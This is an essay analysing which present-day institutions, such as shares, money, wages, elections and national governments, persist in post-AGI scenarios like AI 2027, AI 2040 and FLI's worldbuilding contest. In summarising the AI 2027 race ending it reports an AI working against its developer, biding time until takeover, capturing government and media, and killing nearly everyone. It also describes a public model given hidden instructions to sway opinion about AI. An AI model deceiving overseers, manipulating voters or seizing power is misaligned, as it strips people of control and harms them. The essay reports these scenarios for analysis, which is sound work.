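# Persistence of Money, Wages, Firms and Nation-States in Post-AGI Scenarios

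## What it means for an institution to persist after AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. Researchers, economists, bloggers and contest entrants have described the world after AGI in detail, and their scenarios often keep present-day institutions such as stock markets, companies, basic incomes, elections and national governments. For example, in one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, the Dow Jones index of American share prices passes one million in late 2029, and by the middle of 2030 the AIs have killed nearly everyone.

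A scenario in which the Dow reaches one million requires companies with shareholders, an exchange where the shares trade, a currency to quote them in, and some authority that makes a share worth owning. Kokotajlo and colleagues have a reason to keep these institutions, since the AI in their story is waiting until it is sure of winning and benefits from a calm, familiar world. Other writers keep them in worlds where machines do nearly all the work, but give no reason. A persistence assumption is the premise, stated or not, that a present institution still exists in the depicted future. The question is which of these assumptions would hold.

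### AGI, superintelligence and two stretches of time

Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task, is a stronger condition than AGI. An electorate could, with effort, still check advice from AGI, but probably not from a superintelligence. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (Kulveit, 2026) compares people dealing with far more capable systems to a five-year-old whose parents can usually change what the child wants, often just by pointing out consequences. Elections and markets both start from what people want, so they are exposed to this kind of influence in a way that a land registry is not.

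AGI alone also doesn't imply that all human jobs disappear, so a scenario that includes both isn't necessarily careless. *We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, defines AGI as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work, including physical work where computers can control the machines. This makes it feasible to automate everything, but computing power is finite, and some tasks could use so much of it that people remain cheaper.

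The transition period is the first years after AGI, when an institution can persist because inherited laws, owners and officials are still in place. The long run is the period after that, when an institution lasts only if something in the new world sustains it. Restrepo instead uses "long run" to mean the limit of an economy whose computing power grows without bound. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can now perform about 10²¹ operations per second and might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Results about that limit show the direction in which wages and incomes are heading, but not the timing.

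Calendar time can also be a misleading measure of how long an institution lasts. The leading AI in *AI 2027* thinks about 200 times faster than a person, so its copies fit roughly a century of activity into six months of 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that institutions could rise and fall among the AIs in that time. A five-year transition, though short for a court system, could be very long for the AIs whose disputes it hears.

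### Forecasts, plans and contest entries

Authors keep familiar institutions for different reasons, depending on what they are writing. *AI 2027* is a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy and describe it as "not a recommendation or exhortation". They started in the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and discarded drafts until they had one they found plausible. Under this method, an institution stays in the story until some event removes it. That seems reasonable over two or three years. Over longer periods it biases the result towards continuity, because no author will write an event to remove every institution that might fall out of use.

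The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, is a plan, "a recommendation, not a prediction". It came out in July, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A plan needs existing actors who can carry it out, so national governments are in it from the start. It also needs to be clear to its readers. In the discussion of *AI 2040* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one co-author said they had wanted the far-future part to be more concrete than leaving the problems to AIs, though the same person thought that "in practice we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". A commenter there thought an ordinary smart reader must be able to grasp the arrangement from one paragraph and find it fair. These are good reasons to put something in a plan, but they have no bearing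 on whether it would last.

The Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, which offered up to $100,000 in prizes, drew 144 teams. Each entry had to satisfy judges and describe a hopeful world in 2045, at least five years after AGI. The organisers told entrants that "worldbuilding is not prediction". The worlds had to be plausible and consistent, but did not have to be the most probable. If a team keeps elections or companies in its world, that is at most evidence of what its members found attractive and believable.

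### Names and functions

An institution in a post-AGI scenario may persist only in name. A president who ratifies whatever an AI advises still holds the office but no longer makes the decisions. In the ending of *AI 2027* with the million-point Dow, the authorities of 2028 "almost always accept" the AI's recommendations, and a year later leaders and managers are going through the motions. The Dow has a similar problem, because a share price is what investors will pay for a claim on future profits, and in late 2029 they are still paying for claims that will be worthless within months.

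In Britain, a bill becomes an Act of Parliament only with the monarch's agreement, which the UK Parliament's *Royal Assent* page describes as a formality today. The last refusal came in 1708, when Queen Anne turned down a bill for settling the militia in Scotland, according to the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders*. In *The English Constitution* (1867), the journalist Walter Bagehot based his account of the British system on a distinction between its "dignified" parts, which win and keep the population's reverence, and its "efficient" parts, which govern. The Crown has lasted as a dignified part for centuries after its veto fell out of use.

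The comparison is limited because, when monarchs stopped refusing bills, the decision stayed with people, namely ministers and members of Parliament, whom an electorate could eventually remove. In *AI 2027* it moves to a system that nobody can remove. One way to tell the cases apart is by what would happen if the office-holder refused. If a British monarch refused assent, the bill would not become law and there would be a constitutional crisis, whereas a president who refused the AI in the last months of that scenario would change nothing, since everyone knows the AIs could overpower them.

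An institution's function can also persist after the institution itself is gone. In the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, an AI centrally plans production, which prices and markets coordinate elsewhere. Resources such as steel still have to be allocated, even without a market.

### How persistence gets into a scenario

Sometimes an institution persists in a scenario because the contest rules require it. The Future of Life Institute's rules stipulated that in 2045 the United States, the European Union and China have a steady if uneasy balance of power, and that there have been no major wars. An entrant could therefore hardly describe a world without the United States. The rules also had less obvious effects. Entrants had to supply a timeline with data points for the years from 2022 to 2045, and the organisers gave "GDP rises by 25%" as an example. GDP adds up goods and services at market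 prices, so a team that followed the example would have kept prices, a currency and a statistics office, perhaps without deciding to.

Other authors argue for persistence. Rudolf, in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, disputes the common remark that money won't matter after AGI. He argues that AI which replaces labour makes the non-human factors of production, such as factories and data centres, relatively more important, and entrenches whoever already holds power. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality after full automation, argues that democracy could outlast the economic need for workers. Real power, they write, can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production, and the capacity to destroy may stay widely spread. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, endorses Kulveit's objection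 that after full automation the human share of useful capacity for violence also goes to zero.

A third group openly assumes persistence as a simplification. Restrepo assumes a competitive equilibrium, in which workers and owners of computing power each earn the value of what they add to output, and explains that this "highlights the key economic forces at play". The model could describe an actual society only if ownership and contracts held there, but Restrepo presents the equilibrium as a modelling choice. Kulveit objects to narrow models that economists present as forecasts, but not to those with clearly marked assumptions. Kulveit calculates that if an analysis ignores ten considerations that could each overturn its result, and the usual view has a 60% chance of being right on each, the analysis holds in 0.6% of possible worlds. That figure treats the ten as independent. If the usual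 view tended to be right on all of them or wrong on all of them, the chance would be higher, but at most 60%.

The remaining kind of persistence assumption is the unexamined default, for which the author gives no reason and considers no alternative. Authors rarely acknowledge making one, but Cunningham (2026) admits in *Taking AGI Literally* to having worked on the economics of AI for two years and never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything humans can. Professional incentives may help keep such defaults in place. An economist who replied to Kulveit's essay reported that reviewers dislike unfamiliar setups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish.

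It is not always clear which description fits. Trammell and Patel say they are exploring what follows "if we accept" a certain model of inequality. Zvi lists further premises he sees as implicit, including that humans remain the main holders of capital and that everyone respects private property at unlimited scale. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who calls the presumption about property "unflagged". Trammell and Patel do argue that maintaining private property could keep power widely distributed. That is a reason to want the institution, but predicting that it will persist requires a different argument, and authors often don't keep the two separate.

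### Three questions to ask of each institution

Three questions apply to every institution, however it arose in the scenario: what sustains it now, whether that condition survives in the depicted world, and for how long.

Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* gives an account of democracy that answers all three. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argues that national power has depended on a strong economy, which in turn needed an educated and fairly independent workforce. These workers demanded democracy and then a share of the wealth. Cheap AI labour removes much of that pressure, but Alexander thinks "legacy democracies" might continue "at least for a while". On this account, democracy may survive the transition despite losing much of its economic support, but its long-run prospects remain open.

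Besides momentum, an institution could persist because people in office during the transition build a new support to replace the old one. For instance, they could require AIs to obey the elected government over the company that made them, a possibility Alexander takes seriously. Trammell and Patel compare this to how people started going to the gym once work no longer kept them fit.

Institutions often depend on other institutions. Kulveit points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation. That right depends on the state's monopoly on violence, its ability to monitor what people do and its willingness to act as an independent enforcer. Assuming stable property therefore means assuming a government that can and will enforce it. Firms, on the economist Ronald Coase's account, exist because organising work inside a hierarchy is sometimes cheaper than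 buying it on the market. AI may lower both costs, which makes its effect on firms hard to predict.

### How old these institutions are

The institutions differ widely in age, and the dates depend partly on what one counts. London merchants founded the Muscovy Company, a joint-stock company, in 1555, and the Dutch East India Company sold shares to the public in 1602, but founders in Britain could not set up a company by simple registration until 1844. People have worked for wages since antiquity, but wage labour became the ordinary livelihood of most people largely through industrialisation, which began in Britain in the late eighteenth century and reached other countries later. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, and the United States abolished slavery in 1865.

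Writers on international relations often trace the sovereign state to the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. The idea that each state belongs to a nation spread later, with the French Revolution and nineteenth-century nationalism. Many of today's states are younger still, and United Nations membership has grown from 51 in 1945 to 193 now.

Fiat money, which the issuer does not promise to exchange for metal, has medieval precedents in China, and European governments resorted to it in wartime. It became the world's normal money only after August 1971, when President Nixon ended the dollar's convertibility into gold. Universal suffrage is about as recent in some rich countries. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, France in 1944, and Switzerland, at the federal level, in February 1971.

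## What the AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios keep and drop

Most of these institutions are still running in 2029 in *AI 2027*, and many last through the 2030s in *AI 2040*. Largely the same forecasters wrote both, the first as a forecast and the second as a plan. They had different reasons for keeping institutions in each, and gave no reason for keeping some of them.

The two endings of *AI 2027* share a plot up to October 2027. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, has automated its research with a series of AIs, and its Chinese rival DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, seems to be working against the company. A whistleblower leaks a memo about this, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model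 whose reasoning people can read, and builds better ones from there.

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe their forecast as much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards, because AI's effects on the world only start to compound in 2027. Their account of wages, shares and governments in 2029 is therefore less certain. The dates are also uncertain. The forecasters thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. By July 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of a podcast interview.

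### The race ending

In AI 2027, AI starts to take jobs in late 2026, and by October 2027 it does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024. More people lose their jobs in 2028, after Agent-4's successor, Agent-5, is released to the public. Copies of Agent-5 inside the government manage the transition so well that people do not mind losing their jobs. Tax revenue rises as fast as GDP, and politicians who take the AI's advice are unusually generous to those who have lost out.

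Displaced workers also find new work for a while. The United States and China waive the usual regulations in their AI-planned special economic zones, and Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones. Workers move there for very high salaries and packages of shares, and Agent-5 directs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build its factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

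Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that a centrally planned zone has private investors and hired workers because the robot economy trades with the human one. At first, the robot economy depends on shipments from outside, and the human economy is full of equipment it can convert. Later, it can make its own supplies and needs more than people could provide. The trade mostly depends on the early need for human supplies, and by late 2029 only a few niche industries still sell to the robots. For example, people find old, unused equipment and sell it as scrap at collection sites.

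Finance lasts longer than paid work. Early investors in the zones are trillionaires by late 2029, which makes it easy to persuade other countries to host more of them. Most other people either collect what Kokotajlo and colleagues call an "incredibly luxurious universal basic income" or perform "a charade" of doing their jobs. The charade includes political leaders as well as managers. The scenario gives no reason why anyone keeps it up when the basic income is so generous, but habit and status are plausible reasons.

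AI 2027 explains why the government still exists. Agent-5 could plausibly have launched a coup by the end of 2027, but people might still have managed to shut it down, and they had nuclear weapons. An AI that wants the resources of space loses very little by waiting a few years, so it works through the existing political system. This explains why government in general survives, but it is a weaker explanation for any particular institution, since a basic income without a stock market might have kept people just as calm.

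By early 2030, robots and factories have filled the zones and large parts of the ocean, but the AI still gets permission before it builds where people live. Permission is easy to get because the AI has captured government and the media, and trillions of dollars are at stake. About three months later, the AI kills nearly everyone. The rules about who may build where are therefore among the last human institutions to disappear, although by then they no longer restrain anything.

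The race ending of AI 2027 covers November 2028 without mentioning the American presidential election, so readers cannot tell whether the vote took place. The winner would have made little difference, because by then most decisions already follow Agent-5's advice.

AI 2027 keeps a kind of office even after humans are extinct. Bioengineered human-like creatures sit in office-like surroundings all day, looking at readouts and approving of everything, because this satisfies some of the drives that Agent-4 acquired in training. It is the only workplace in either ending that AI 2027 explains without reference to what people need.

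### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain. The Act lets the American government direct private industry for national defence. The companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI-relevant computing from 20% to 50%. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that this works only because the companies' leaders cooperate. In return for places in the merged organisation, the leaders accept token payments and bring no lawsuits, though property law is still in force.

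In early 2028, OpenBrain is valued at $10 trillion and wants to convert car factories to make robots. A fraction of a percent of its equity is enough to buy the factories it needs, and the owners accept because they expect huge profits and access to the new designs. The shares are useful at this stage because OpenBrain needs physical assets that other people own.

AI 2027 gives the November 2028 election more attention than any other institution. The Oversight Committee, now five to ten technology executives and about as many officials, controls an AI that could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Its members support different candidates, and all of them can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI, so nobody can get secret help. They decide to give both major parties the same access, partly out of idealism and partly because somebody might blow the whistle if they did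 not. They also expect Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if the committee picks the winner. A fair election therefore depends on a divided committee whose members watch one another, and on outsiders who can still expose or resist favoritism.

The AI has some influence on the vote. In May 2028 the public gets a smaller version of the superintelligent model, with undisclosed instructions to improve public feeling about AI. The Vice President, who was trailing badly in March, leads by five points in September and wins easily. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the recovery to a peace deal with China, a slower arms build-up and greater openness from the administration. But a widely used product that makes voters feel better about AI would probably also help the candidate whose administration had promoted it.

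Both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses a job. By 2029 basic incomes and foreign aid have ended poverty, including in developing countries. Some people still work in "makeshift government jobs". The scenario does not explain why a government would create such jobs when it already pays a generous income to people without work.

In the scenario, nearly all government revenue is on course to come from taxing the AI companies, "or perhaps nationalizing" them. The scenario compares this to a poor country with giant oil fields and refers readers to *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series arguing that governments and companies living off AI lose their reason to invest in people. Nationalisation would matter a great deal to the wealthy, because the same passage describes a booming stock market that turns billionaires into trillionaires, and the AI companies' shares would then be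 worth whatever the government chose to pay. The scenario does not say which of the two to expect.

In AI 2027, wealth still buys things in 2029. Everyone has enough, but Manhattan penthouses move further out of the average person's reach because they are positional goods, which are valued for their place, rank or originality and can't be multiplied. Someone must still record who owns them and remove trespassers, which the scenario leaves out. It does limit what wealth can achieve, since even the richest tycoon ranks below the tiny group who control the AIs.

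Property also extends into space. In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate directly, and the American AI gets rights to most of the resources in space because its side is stronger. Because neither AI trusts the other, they design a new AI whose first priority is to enforce the treaty, and both countries replace their chips with ones that can run only that AI. The treaty divides space between the two sides but leaves open who owns what within each. Kokotajlo and colleagues list the allocation of property rights in space among the decisions people would still have to make collectively, along with whether someone may upload their brain and make any number of copies.

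National governments change most. In AI 2027, protests in China around 2030 lead to a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, followed by democratic elections. Similar events occur in other countries. Countries then join a "highly-federalized world government" that bears the United Nations' name but is obviously under US control. AI 2027 describes this government in one sentence and does not say which powers the member countries keep.

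### The authors' note about 2035

In a footnote to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they "don't mean to imply that this is the long-run status quo." They expect the world to change much more dramatically by 2035 or so. They think most people would find the long-run outcome very good compared with their own expectations in 2025, and they recommend the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* to readers interested in what it might be like.

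The note answers part of the charge that the scenario keeps familiar institutions by default. The penthouses and basic incomes of 2029 belong to the start of a transition period and are not meant as the permanent state of the world. Continuity at that stage needs less defence than permanent continuity would.

But the note only limits the forecast and does not explain why the institutions last until 2030, or which would fail first. The story also ends five years before the date by which its authors expect much more dramatic change, and they guess that a fully robotic economy could double in size in less than a year.

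Kokotajlo and colleagues go much further on democracy in an appendix on who rules the future. They argue that the committee cannot hold the real power indefinitely while leaving democratic politics alone. AI is cheap by then, so ordinary people should be able to use it to find out who runs their country, and they would demand control. The committee would have to give up its power or subvert democracy to keep it. They consider both outcomes plausible and describe how each might happen.

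On the hopeful path, some members of the committee object to a power grab and alert Congress. Congress could do little against a united committee with all the AIs on its side, but it would have real influence if the committee split. Power might then spread from the committee to Congress and eventually to the public. On the other path, ambitious members purge or buy off the rest. Some may fear that superintelligent investigators would uncover their past crimes if they lost control. The AI might also offer them a way to take over that is nonviolent, superficially democratic and very unlikely to fail. AI 2027 suggests that insiders would probably have settled the matter in 2028, before the public knew about it.

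*AI 2027* considers what would end democracy and declines to predict that it survives, so democracy is not an unexamined default. Neither is paid work, apart from the makeshift jobs, since the scenario explains why it mostly disappears. It is fairer to call shares and money unexamined defaults. *AI 2027* considers whether the committee would respect voters but never whether it would respect shareholders, even though, once the committee controls the AIs, an outside shareholder's claim on OpenBrain is worth something only if the committee or its successor chooses to honour it.

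AI 2027 presents its slowdown ending as a best guess at how people might "successfully muddle through", with a good deal of luck and with virtuous people winning the power struggles. It does not offer this ending as a plan to aim for.

### AI 2040 as a plan

Alexander, who wrote some of *AI 2040* but is not a listed author, summarises the plan in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the story, the United States makes only good decisions by stipulation, while every other country behaves as it naturally would. Because this puts unusually wise people in charge of American institutions, the survival of those institutions is less informative than China's agreement to the central deal, which the authors had to make believable.

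Under the deal, the two governments locate an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. From the mid-2030s until 2040, they hold AI at about the level of the best human experts. Most of the institutions in *AI 2040* therefore have to survive AGI for a decade, whereas those in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* have to survive superintelligence for about two years. Much of the rest of the scenario depends on this pause. Kokotajlo similarly says in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox that life in 2037 could have been quite different without each of the earlier steps.

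The plan depends on national governments. It has no global regulator, so each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it does. Other countries join as observers with little say, in exchange for access to the AIs, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. This is close to the opposite of *AI 2027*, which ends up with a world government. The plan avoids one because the deal has to work between two states that expect each other to cheat.

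The governments also agree to cap economic growth at one doubling a year, with world GDP already growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33. They enforce the cap through a cap-and-trade system for computing power, in which governments fix the total and users trade permits. *Introducing Plan A* explains the danger of leaving growth uncontrolled. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and an equally large Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times bigger after ten years and could crush its rival. According to a footnote that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's announcement, world GDP rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, or between seven and eight doublings in ten years, a little below the cap.

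The special economic zones in *AI 2027* let AIs build without the usual regulations. *AI 2040* also has such zones, but there governments restrict AI-driven growth to them so that every party to the deal can watch it, because the technology that cures cancer could also produce biological weapons.

By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, compared with just under half today, counting children. A citizens' dividend that rises with the supply of computing power replaces lost wages. A news item on the trading platform Webull quotes the plan as funding the dividend with most of the fees from compute and robot permits. The dividend starts at $25,000 a year in Alexander's summary and $45,000 in the Webull item, which also mentions an average payment of $1,200 a year to each adult outside the United States and China.

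Citizenship therefore still determines how much of the new wealth a person receives. According to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI*, the only reason given for paying foreigners less is that American politics seemed unlikely to produce anything more equal, even with wise leaders. That is a considered reason for keeping the distinction, but it has more to do with the politics of the early 2030s than with what would maintain the distinction later.

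The existing AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, also survive and go on training and selling models. However, they must publish how they train their AIs and what happens in their research clusters, and the governments cap what their models can do. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that data centres built after the deal should be destroyed if the deal breaks down, so that a renewed race would start from roughly the old position. A company's property right in such a data centre is much weaker than it would be today.

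Kokotajlo keeps many companies in the scenario because he thinks it would be terrible if a few chief executives or one president controlled all the most capable AIs. In his account, other companies can catch up because research is published and there is no intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve themselves. By 2037, AI is a commodity with many equivalent products, disclosure rules resemble those for food labels, and no company is powerful enough to manipulate elections.

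A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the American government would probably just take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the legal powers exist, the companies are unpopular, and candidates competing to sound tough on AI would be drawn to the simplest proposal. The reader also doubted that a government that believed superintelligence was so dangerous would leave it in private hands. *AI 2027* gives this objection some support, since its slowdown ending includes what it calls a soft nationalisation. The *AI 2040* plan explains why having many companies would be better and how they could keep up with each other, but this doesn't answer whether a frightened government would allow it.

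Elections continue, and voters, politicians and journalists use AI forecasters to judge what a policy would do. *Introducing Plan A* calls this its "excuse" for the political will that the plan requires. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that today's political factions would be "totally destroyed and rebuilt" by 2037, and that many ideologies would give way to new ones, some of them discovered by AIs. He thinks society would change faster than ever before, but more slowly than the AIs' speed suggests, because people would still think at their usual pace. In the scenario's account of 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are safe, the AIs get the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while elected leaders keep control of everyday policy.

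*AI 2040* puts the chance of anything like its plan happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does happen. The scenario is therefore poor evidence that companies and elections will last, but it describes in some detail what would have to be true for them to last through the 2030s.

### Galaxies

An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover what happens after superintelligence arrives. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the authors kept this material out of the main text because they worried Washington policymakers would find it strange to read about auctions for galaxies.

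The epilogue gives people space claims, which are legal titles to resources beyond Earth. The LessWrong post *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes a system in which people receive claims widely and can sell them for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before AGI end up with far more of the universe than everyone else. The post objects to this result. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it treats even that as somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium, and reserving 10% for people who behaved altruistically. Everyone would have certain universal rights regardless of what they owned.

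Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* quotes the authors' suggestion for enforcing ownership of something so distant. Every probe sent to colonise another star system could carry a "nightwatchman" superintelligence to police the colony. It would be designed to replace the courts and police that support property on Earth.

Property in space is one of the most thoroughly examined institutions in either scenario. The authors propose an enforcer and weigh different timetables, though the details are illustrative. One AI Futures Project co-author would in practice hand most of these problems to the AIs, but also thinks that making the AIs philosophically competent enough might be very difficult.

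The weaker part of the argument concerns wealth on Earth. The critic reports that the authors consider massive redistribution politically impossible, which gives some reason to expect existing fortunes to survive the 2030s. But a billionaire can buy a galaxy only if its owner wants something the billionaire has. When machines can make almost anything, that might be a Manhattan penthouse or an original painting, and how many galaxies these would buy is unclear.

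### The institutions compared

The extinction of 2030 removes every human institution in the race ending, so that column shows late 2029.

| Institution | *AI 2027*, race ending | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | *AI 2040*, from published summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Altered: mostly a charade. Reason for the decline, none for the charade | Altered: makeshift government jobs. No reason for these jobs | Altered: 8% of Americans have jobs. Reason: AIs and robots produce more cheaply |
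| Welfare payments | Altered: luxurious basic income. Reason: fast-growing revenue and AI-advised politicians | Altered: generous basic income. Reason: the same, plus election promises | Altered: citizens' dividend. Reason: replaces lost wages |
| Shares and private fortunes | Kept. Partial reason: investors finance the zones, and the AI wants calm | Kept. Reason in 2028 (OpenBrain needs factories), none for 2029 | Kept. Reason: large redistribution is politically out of reach |
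| Money and prices | Kept, with AI planning inside the zones. No reason for money | Kept. No reason | Altered: dividend rises with computing power. Reason: extreme deflation in other goods |
| AI companies | Altered: the AI controls OpenBrain's computing power. Reason: people trust its advice | Altered: rivals merge into OpenBrain. Reason: protecting its lead over China | Altered: many companies, with published research and capped models. Reason: spreading power |
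| Elections | Not mentioned | Kept in 2028, uncertain later. Reason: divided committee and risk of exposure | Kept, with AI forecasters advising voters. Partial reason: wise American choices are a premise |
| National governments | Kept in name. Reason: the AI avoids the risk of an open coup | Altered: members of a US-controlled world government. Little reason for this form | Kept. Reason: the deal relies on states that check each other |
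| Property in space | Not mentioned | Altered: the AIs divide it between the two sides. Reason: relative strength. Individual shares left open | Altered: tradable claims to galaxies. Reason: concrete illustration, with AIs to decide in practice |

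## What contest rules fixed and what entrants changed

*AI 2027* could drop any institution that seemed likely to fail. Entrants to the Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest had less freedom, because they all had to keep the present great powers in their world of 2045. The institute is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its contest drew 144 teams, with 352 people from 44 countries, and 20 teams became finalists.

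### What the rules kept

Two of the organisers explained this choice in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). They wanted AI to be the one big change, so they kept the rest of the world close to today's. Aguirre ruled out a single world government and a world broken up into countless small powers. He said both were imaginable, but the contest needed some grounding. India, Africa and South America could still rise. The ban on major wars also covered other global catastrophes.

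Aguirre acknowledged some tension between the power of AGI and a world that still looks familiar, and left entrants to explain how the two could coexist. Holding everything else constant is a good way to study one change, but it is harder to justify when that change would itself alter everything else, as AGI probably would.

The questions on the entry form also presupposed some institutions that no rule required. According to the Future of Life Institute's launch post, one question asked where national decision-making power lay in the US, the EU and China, and allowed up to 500 words, while other answers had to stay under 250. Another asked whether wealth was more or less equal than in 2022, as measured by Gini coefficients, a standard index of inequality. A third asked for the life expectancy of the richest 1% and the poorest 20%. Even a team that imagined everyone as equally rich had to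 think in terms of personal wealth.

The yearly data points, with GDP growth as the suggested example, had a similar effect. Judges marked down entries that covered fewer than 23 years, so a full entry needed about two dozen figures, and someone in the imagined world had to still be collecting them.

None of the contest's questions covered jobs, companies, currencies or elections. The closest was about how people were finding fulfilment. Teams could choose whether to keep wages or corporations, as long as the result was plausible and hopeful.

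### The dispute over the constraints

Readers of the launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum argued at length about the rules. One reader expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI and a complete transformation soon after. On that view, no story could be both plausible and within the rules, and the contest would spread false assumptions.

Another reader replied that a world with AGI could go more than six years without a singularity. In one well-known definition of a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the usual rate. If the economy reaches that pace halfway through the eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by at least two years of the faster one. The critic answered that growth on this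 scale would upset world politics anyway. This seems the stronger point against the rules, because they required a steady balance of power as well as a slow takeoff.

One of the organisers defended the setting as interesting "but not too interesting", without claiming it was the most likely. The organiser cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave about a 20% chance of a takeoff longer than 60 months. By that estimate, the contest's long takeoff was already unlikely, and its geopolitical rules made the setting less likely still.

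The harshest critic, posting as Czynski, thought the rules forced every entry to look normal. Czynski cited Yudkowsky's essay *Eutopia is Scary*, which argues that a truly good future would frighten people today much as the present would frighten Benjamin Franklin. Czynski called the contest dishonest and urged entrants to break the rules.

A defender of the contest replied that it covered only 2045, not the final state of human existence. People who had learned to control AI might well ask it to take them to a stranger future slowly. The defender imagined telling an obedient superintelligence to deliver 15% growth a year for 30 years and keep the peace. Czynski objected that the next group to build an AGI would not be so restrained. The defence works for a transition that somebody is deliberately slowing down, but the defender gave no reason to expect that anyone would be able to slow it.

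Kokotajlo also took part, three years before *AI 2027*, and asked whether a looser reading of the rules was acceptable. In Kokotajlo's version, AGI holds all the real power, but people still want the US, the EU and China to matter, so the AGI maintains a balance of power by delegating many decisions to them. The defender thought this was exactly the kind of work the contest wanted, and someone who spoke at least partly for the institute agreed with most of the defender's comment. So an entry could meet the rules even if its great powers were little more than nominal.

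Kokotajlo worried mainly that entrants who need a happy ending would set every uncertain variable to a convenient value, including those nobody can control. He compared it to asking people in January 2020 for hopeful stories about COVID. They would have written about a milder virus and better masks, and policies based on those stories would have failed. He advised the organisers to reward entries for difficult actions and penalise them for relying on good luck.

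### Governments

The Future of Life Institute later interviewed the makers of eight entries for a podcast series. *To Light*, by Mako Yass, won first prize. Two entries took second prize: *Core Central*, by seven Cambridge researchers, and *Peace Through Prophecy*, which the institute's *Imagine A World* credits to Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. *Hall of Mirrors*, mostly Michael Vassar's vision, came third. The futurist David Wood, who blogs as dw2, published the text of another entry.

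*Core Central* goes furthest in replacing the nation-state. *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), an announcement by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes a supercomputer under Antarctica that directs continental, regional and specialised AIs. John Burden, one of the entry's makers, told the Future of Life Institute that governments that adopt the system raise their people's living standards, which leads their neighbours to join. By 2043, all governments have adopted it. Regional blocs that began as trade arrangements have also become more federal.

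The timeline ends just before countries vote on whether to merge. Burden compared that last step to the EU becoming a federation today, with much of the economic and cultural groundwork already done. Nation-states still formally exist in 2045, as the rules required, although the podcast presents this as a world beyond them. The team attributes their decline to competition between governments and places the formal break at the end of the period the contest covers.

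*Peace Through Prophecy* keeps the three great powers but changes how they are governed. Americans still elect representatives, but Congress sets a weighted index of goals, such as life expectancy, social trust and GDP, instead of passing most laws directly. Traders in prediction markets, where people bet on future outcomes, then estimate whether a proposed law would raise the index. If the forecast is favorable and the law respects some basic limits, it passes automatically. In China, provinces that experiment with AI administration gain more freedom, and provincial governors come to dominate the Central Committee. Wagner conceded on the forum that the story makes such reforms look effortless, and called this the main way it was "playing on easy mode".

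Wood's world is more conventional. In *Timeline to 2045*, which answers the contest's questions (dw2, 2022), ranked-choice voting breaks the American two-party system. An AI "house" reviews European legislation but leaves the decision to politicians, and China becomes fully democratic after the mid-2030s. By 2041, everyone on Earth lives in a "full democracy" as rated by the *Economist*. The magazine's ranking is still the measure of democracy, although AGI has been far beyond human understanding for three years. The ranking is a small example of how the contest's required data points could bring in an institution that the author may never have thought about.

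In *Hall of Mirrors* the American government survives with much less capacity. Elected officials bring about change by influencing their supporters and rarely legislate, and most decisions are local. Vassar told the Future of Life Institute that this continues an existing trend, and cited the public trust that the government lost during the pandemic. China, by contrast, remains well run and could make almost everything the world needs.

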